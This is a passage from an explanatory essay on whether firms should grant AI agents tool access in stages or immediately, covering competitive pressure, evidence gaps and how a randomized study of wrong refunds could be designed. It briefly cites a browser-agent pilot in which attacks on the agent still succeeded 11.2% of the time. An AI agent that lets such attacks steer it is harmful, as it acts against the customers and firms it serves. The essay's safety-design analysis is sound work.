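Competition is a harder objection to answer. A rival that connects every tool on the first day may offer faster service at a lower price, and may avoid a serious failure for years. If a failure does come, its customers bear part of the loss. Model developers face the same pressure. When Anthropic began its browser pilot, attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time, and it said that the arrival of other companies' browser agents made its safety work especially urgent. A single firm can't remove that pressure, but it can choose which tools to connect slowly. Waiting a few more weeks to let a model issue refunds, for example, will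 rarely decide whether the firm survives.

### Staged and immediate access compared

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares staged access with immediate access. T-Tech's experiments come closest, but they compare its finished system with human work, a scripted chatbot and a version that needed final confirmation. No group of customers got an agent that had skipped the earlier stages. Anthropic's launch had no comparison group, and its models and safeguards improved while access widened, so the lower attack rates can't be credited to the stages.

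A study testing whether staged access reduces serious incidents would have to be very large. If 1% of firms with immediate access suffered one in a year and staging halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller harms would be much easier to study. A large retailer could connect a language model to its refund tool immediately for some randomly chosen product lines and in stages for the others, then count the wrong refunds in both groups from the first day.
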